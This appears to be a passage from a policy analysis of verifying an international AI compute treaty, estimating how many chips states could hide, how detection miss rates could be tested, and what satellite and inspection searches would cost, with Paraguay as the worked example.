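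The model has two stages, and the interval covers only the first, in which the cheat must divert the chips without leaving proof. In the second, the cheat must run them for years without being discovered. The scenario's developers think the other side would very likely detect a project of that size, but they are less sure of this than of their later assumption that lie detectors and better monitoring will settle the matter by 2040.

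Today's total is about 17 million H100-equivalents, so the interval runs from 17,000 to 240,000, with a median of about 85,000. The middle reference cluster is less than 0.2 per cent of the total, or under about 34,000. That is well below the median, so on these figures a major power could probably divert enough chips for one. The largest cluster is about 1.8 per cent of the total, or roughly 300,000. That is above the top of the interval, so the chance that a major power could divert enough chips for one is less than one in ten.

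Koopmanschap and Barten use public data to estimate a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips, or about 5 per cent, unaccounted for. This is more than three times the 1.5 per cent in *Introducing Plan A*, presumably in part because investigators in that scenario have access to company records.

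A low-capability state acting alone is in a much weaker position than China. China has its own chip factories and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, of which 85,000 would be 5 per cent, while a low-capability state has to import every chip. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects the American and Chinese governments to be able to build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders have. *Introducing Plan A* says no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI, and brings the rest in later as observers with little real say.

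But a low-capability state might not be acting alone. If China or the United States hid 85,000 H100-equivalents, it could put them abroad, where they would fill nearly three middle-sized clusters. The starting probabilities for friendly host states would then be correlated, because they would all depend on one decision by the Chinese or US government. An inspectorate that learned of a large gap in a major power's chip accounts should raise its estimate of the probability of a hidden cluster in every plausible host state, including those with clean records.

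Plan A can tolerate the hidden 1.5 per cent because it aims to finish most of its safety work before a secret project of that size could gain a decisive advantage, which the group calculates would take more than a decade. A treaty meant to prevent anyone from training a model above 10^26 FLOP has no such margin of time, since the middle cluster could train one in 100 days.

### Do these numbers mean anything?

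Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability of finding a hidden site. They say that the smallest site a government could find depends on what intelligence agencies achieve by combining all their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information. The AI Futures Project gives an interval stated to the nearest tenth of a per cent, but acknowledges that its team had different intuitions and remains very uncertain.

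There is a good case for not giving a number. Multiplying three guesses gives a result that looks like a measurement, and a diplomat who hears "0.012 per cent" may not ask where it came from. Even the best-studied input is highly uncertain, since Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 80 per cent of chip smuggling comes to light.

However, anyone who says inspections would "probably work" is also guessing the miss rates, just less openly. The calculation shows which guess matters most. In the original example with a shared failure, halving the satellite miss rate from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the remaining probability from 0.112 to 0.106 per cent, while halving the chance of shared failure lowers it to 0.062 per cent. An inspectorate with money for only one improvement should therefore look for whatever could defeat all its methods at once. Large errors in the inputs would change these percentages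 but not that conclusion.

### Tests that could supply the numbers

The simplest test is a blind search. One team lists every data centre in a country, and a second team searches without seeing the list. If the second team finds all n sites, n limits how high its true miss rate could plausibly be. A team with a miss rate of m would find them all with probability (1 − m)^n, so testers can calculate how many sites would bring that probability below 5 per cent for a given m.

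| Miss rate to rule out | Sites needed, all found |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 1.2% or more | 249 |

Testers can easily arrange fourteen sites. Testing the joint miss rate from the first example, shown in the last row, would require running all three methods on 249 sites, with at least one method finding each site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. There are far too few 400 MW sites for such a test, so testers can't directly measure shared failure at the size where it matters most.

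Military analysts have long had a similar problem. Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained software on fewer than 100 Chinese surface-to-air missile sites, and it averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy on test images from China. They then ran it on about 19.6 million image tiles covering a large area of south-eastern China, and it flagged about 9,300 of them. An error rate of 1.8 per cent would have produced some 350,000 false alarms. The search raised far fewer flags than the test score implied, whereas the refinery software described earlier did worse in its nationwide search than in its tests. No one could have predicted either result from the test images alone, so a blind test for data centres should cover a whole country.

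Where no complete list of sites exists, two teams can search separately and compare results. If one finds 40 sites, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so they have probably missed 10. This estimate again assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams tend to find the same easy sites, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of what they missed will be too low.

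None of these tests involves anyone trying to hide a data centre. To test that, an inspectorate would need a red team, a group that acts as the cheat, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends for its own proposals. A volunteer government could leave one real data centre off its declaration and tell only two or three officials. A red team could also fit out a warehouse with chillers and 6.5 MW of electric heaters, or set up a front company and try to buy 5,000 chips. If inspectors overlooked the warehouse, they could go back through the images, the utility's records and the orders for chillers to see whether the checks had failed for separate reasons or for the same one.

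The inspectorate would then have to decide what to publish. Member states need the miss rates to judge a clean record, but a detailed account of how the red team evaded detection would help a state hide a real cluster. The inspectorate could publish how many of the red team's sites inspectors found at each size and keep the concealment methods secret.

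## What would it cost to check a country?

Inspectors would have to repeat their search every year in perhaps a hundred countries, so its cost matters as well as its accuracy. Image sellers and the IAEA publish enough figures to draw up a rough budget for one country. The example here is Paraguay, where inspectors would be looking for a cluster of 30,000 H100-equivalents, the middle reference size.

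### Cutting down the map

Resolution usually affects the price of a satellite image more than anything else, according to SkyWatch's *Satellite Imagery Pricing*, from the marketplace where Epoch AI buys most of its images. A competitor's price list, SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025), gives $12 per square kilometre for a new image with pixels of 31 to 50 cm, and $30 for one with pixels of 16 to 30 cm. Only the sharper kind would let an analyst count the fans on a chiller. Photographing the whole of Paraguay once would cost:

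407,000 km² × $12 ≈ $4.9 million

407,000 km² × $30 ≈ $12.2 million

Most of that money would go to imaging scrub and pasture. The Chaco, the dry plain in the west, makes up about 60 per cent of the country and has only a few per cent of its people. A 40 MW site needs a strong power supply and a road that can carry a transformer weighing tens of tonnes. Epoch AI says that even data centres that start on their own generators almost always connect to the grid eventually. They therefore need a substation nearby, so inspectors can begin with a map of substations.

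SkyFi's minimum order for a new image is 25 km², a square five kilometres across. If we assume that Paraguay has 120 substations on its high-voltage network, 120 orders would cover the land within about 2.5 km of each one. A more cautious search would use squares ten kilometres across and, assuming that half of each square has no suitable road, skip that half.

| Area photographed | Square kilometres | Cost at $12 | Cost at $30 |
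|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 407,000 | $4.9 million | $12.2 million |
| 10 km squares around substations | 12,000 | $144,000 | $360,000 |
| The same squares, only near suitable roads | 6,000 | $72,000 | $180,000 |
| 5 km squares around substations | 3,000 | $36,000 | $90,000 |

The smallest search covers less than 1 per cent of the country, but it relies on an accurate map, and a host hiding a cluster could leave a substation off that map. Paraguay gets nearly all its electricity from a few large dams, so analysts could draw their own map by following the power lines from there. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the power lines that serve aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

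A builder who knew about this method could put the hall 15 km down a private line, or run it on its own generators in the Chaco. Free Sentinel-2 images would show a large new building there in clear weather. Radar also works through cloud, and SkyFi sells new radar images with three-metre pixels for $1,150 per strip of 1,500 km²:

407,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 271 strips

271 × $1,150 ≈ $312,000

That would cover the whole country for a fortieth of the price of the sharpest ordinary images. Radar at that resolution can show a new hall but not what kind of cooling equipment it has, so analysts would still need to buy a sharper image of anything suspicious.

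### A year in Paraguay

The IAEA's accounts give a rough price for a visit. In the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the three divisions that carry out inspections have €68.6 million for 2026. The agency's budget is the same size as in 2025, when its inspectors made nearly 3,000 field verifications:

€68.6 million ÷ 3,000 ≈ €23,000, or about $26,000 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro

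This average includes the time those divisions spend evaluating states, but leaves out most equipment and laboratory work. Looking for servers in a textile mill should take less time than measuring plutonium, though inspectors who travel at short notice pay more for flights.

The high case uses a price of $65 per square kilometre for a new 30 cm image, from Land Info's *Buying Satellite Imagery*, a reseller's price list. The low case assumes that software flags the same 73 buildings as in the earlier example, since factories and warehouses tend to be near substations, and that all but five can be explained using sharper images.

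| | Low case | High case | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images near substations | 3,000 km² × $12 = $36,000 | 6,000 km² × $65, twice a year = $780,000 | SkyFi (low), Land Info (high) |
| Sharper images of flagged buildings | 73 × 25 km² × $30 ≈ $55,000 | None, since the first images are sharp enough | SkyFi |
| Radar images of the whole country | None, using free images instead | $312,000 | SkyFi |
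| Analysts | Half a post = $75,000 | Two posts = $300,000 | Assumption: $150,000 per post |
| Trade data | $10,000 | $50,000 | Assumption |
| Site visits | 5 × $26,000 = $130,000 | 20 × $26,000 = $520,000 | IAEA average; number of visits assumed |
| Total | About $306,000 | About $1.96 million | |

The 20 visits in the high case are to the five unexplained buildings and 15 sites with large grid connections.

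In the low case, two thirds of the money goes on analysts and visits. In the high case, more than half goes on images, because inspectors photograph twice the area, twice as often, at more than five times the price. An inspectorate buying for a hundred countries could presumably negotiate a discount. But Land Info's standard price covers images with up to 15 per cent cloud cover, and lowering that limit to 5 per cent costs another $20 per square kilometre, which would add $240,000 to the high case.

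False alarms can cost more than the images. A sharp image of one building costs $750, and a visit costs about 35 times as much. If sharp images explained only half of the 73 flagged buildings, inspectors would have to visit the other 37 for about $960,000, raising the low-case total to more than $1.1 million.

Looking for smaller clusters raises the cost. The cooling equipment for 5,000 chips would also suit a hospital, so a search at that size might flag 500 buildings instead of 73. If images left one in ten of those unexplained, the visits alone would cost $1.3 million. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that lowering a treaty's threshold also raises costs because more people become able to break the rules.

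Paraguay is also fairly cheap to search because its grid is small. A rich low-capability state such as Italy might have 2,000 comparable substations. That would raise the first row of the low case from $36,000 to $600,000, and the software would flag many more buildings.

### What nuclear inspectors spend

The IAEA has €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026. It reported that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That comes to about €130,000 per location, or €900,000 (about $1 million) per state. The per-state average is between the low and high cases for Paraguay.

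Spending on individual states can differ widely from the average. Iran alone has a budget line of €10.5 million, about 15 per cent of what the three inspection divisions spend. The budget groups other states by type of agreement and has no separate line for those with little nuclear material. But two of the three divisions set aside only €342,000 and €295,000 for all their states that have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no Additional Protocol. Either sum is roughly the low-case cost of checking Paraguay.

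The IAEA can spend little on states that have few or no declared nuclear facilities to inspect. An AI inspectorate could not save money this way, because it would be searching for undeclared sites.

The low case uses 193 images of Paraguay a year, so checking a hundred similar countries would take 19,300, nearly seven times as many as the IAEA acquired in 2025. The IAEA budgets €2.9 million for analysing satellite images and related information, or about €1,000 per image, including analysts' time.

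Open-source tracking is much cheaper, because researchers mostly watch sites they already know about. At SkyFi's price, one new sharp image of each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's set would cost $72,000. One analyst on a research fellowship, who had also contributed to Epoch AI's project, produced the Federation of American Scientists study of data centres in Ajman and Memphis. A small team can evidently monitor known sites around the world.

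### Costs that countries share

A hundred countries like Paraguay would cost between $31 million and $196 million a year. Some work, however, needs doing only once for all of them. Chip companies would report their sales to one registry, and the same image-search software could run on every country. The IAEA's budget for safeguards computing systems, €18.2 million a year, gives an idea of the scale. If the shared systems cost between $5 million and $20 million a year (an assumption), the total would be:

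Low case: $31 million + $5 million = $36 million

High case: $196 million + $20 million = $216 million

The high total is about 10 per cent more than the IAEA spends on verification. The range works out to about $2 to $13 a year for each of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and a chip costs around $35,000.

Spending on the shared systems can also reduce the cost in each country. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that good chip tracking would make a search necessary only when a treaty begins. If they are right, most of Paraguay's bill would be a one-off. The satellite budget could then shrink after the first year, though inspectors would need to be very sure of the registry before they stopped looking.

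### Who pays?

| Work | Shared or separate for each country | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting chip sales | Shared | Chip companies and distributors |
| Registry and image-search software | Shared | Inspectorate |
| Images, analysts and visits | Separate | Inspectorate |
| Declarations, grid records and escorts for inspectors | Separate | Host state |

Chip companies already keep most of the records they would have to report. Scher and colleagues propose that manufacturers and distributors hand over sales records for the previous few years, which international inspectors would spot-check. Spot-checking would save inspectors time and let companies keep more of their customer lists private. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for a hidden cluster. Governments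 would have to pay for this, but inspectors would no longer have to guess how many missing chips had failed.

In a host state with no data centres, one official might spend a few weeks a year filing a declaration of zero, getting a list of large customers from the electricity company and accompanying any visitors. That could still burden a ministry with only one person who understands computing. The IAEA has a similar problem with small nuclear authorities and runs a training programme for them called COMPASS. The IAEA's regular budget for training member states in 2026 is only €0.96 million, and it needs another €3.6 million in voluntary contributions. An AI treaty that relied on good reports from small states would need more secure funding for this training.

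The inspectorate's funding might be unreliable too. IAEA members held the agency's 2026 budget at the previous year's level, with no increase for inflation. G-77 and China (2026), speaking for a large group of developing countries, noted that the 2027 draft again left out the price adjustment and called this another reduction of 3.8 per cent. Members also owed €124.2 million, equal to nearly a third of the contributions due for 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

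These shortages affect the work an AI inspectorate would need most. The IAEA lists €40.2 million of verification work for 2026 that its regular budget doesn't cover. This includes €1.7 million for satellite imagery, more than a third of the amount required. A yearly fee on AI chips could give an inspectorate steadier income. Governments would have to collect it, since inspectors shouldn't depend on payments from the companies whose records they check.

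### Who should do the searching?

Intelligence agencies already have spy satellites, informants and analysts, so a treaty could rely on them instead of duplicating them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power without another country's cooperation. It gives two reasons. First, technology for checking how declared chips are used is of little help if the other side might have large unreported data centres. Second, governments may need an agreement before that technology is ready, in which case the agencies would have to do much of the work of certifying compliance.

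IFP proposes that intelligence agencies look for hidden sites by combining intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and intelligence on the chip supply chain. The proposal is modeled on how American agencies track material for nuclear weapons to support IAEA investigations. Few other proposals are aimed directly at hidden sites. IFP's other five recommendations on verification technology mostly concern ways to check what known chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten found a similar imbalance in eight treaty proposals, which focus less on finding hidden chips than on controlling declared ones.

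IFP wants the agencies to focus on foreign competitors with large amounts of computing power. Paraguay would be a low priority until someone had a specific reason to suspect it, and an inspectorate is better suited to routinely searching a hundred countries like it.

Small states could also object that they would have to trust findings they can't check. An agency that reports a cluster in Paraguay may withhold its evidence to protect an informant. Paraguay's neighbours then couldn't tell whether the finding was sound, mistaken or political, and they would have the same difficulty with a report that the country had no cluster. They have good reason to ask for more than an agency's word, since governments wrongly expected to find weapons stockpiles in Iraq in 2003.

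An inspectorate could use secret tips to decide where to look, then rely on evidence it can share, such as commercial images. SkyFi's *Buy Satellite & Geospatial Data* advertises existing images from $15 and new ones from $200, so even a small foreign ministry could buy its own picture of a disputed building. Land Info's standard licence covers only a single user's internal work, so the inspectorate would need to pay for wider rights to share the images it bought. Small states could also share analysts. At the salary assumed above, five analysts shared by ten countries would cost each country $75,000 a year.

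Those states could use pictures to check that a building exists and has heavy cooling equipment, but they could not check an intercepted message about who owns the chips inside. They would depend most on the major powers when those powers had the most to hide. If the United States had moved 30,000 of its own chips to a friendly country, for example, American intelligence would be the least likely source to report it.
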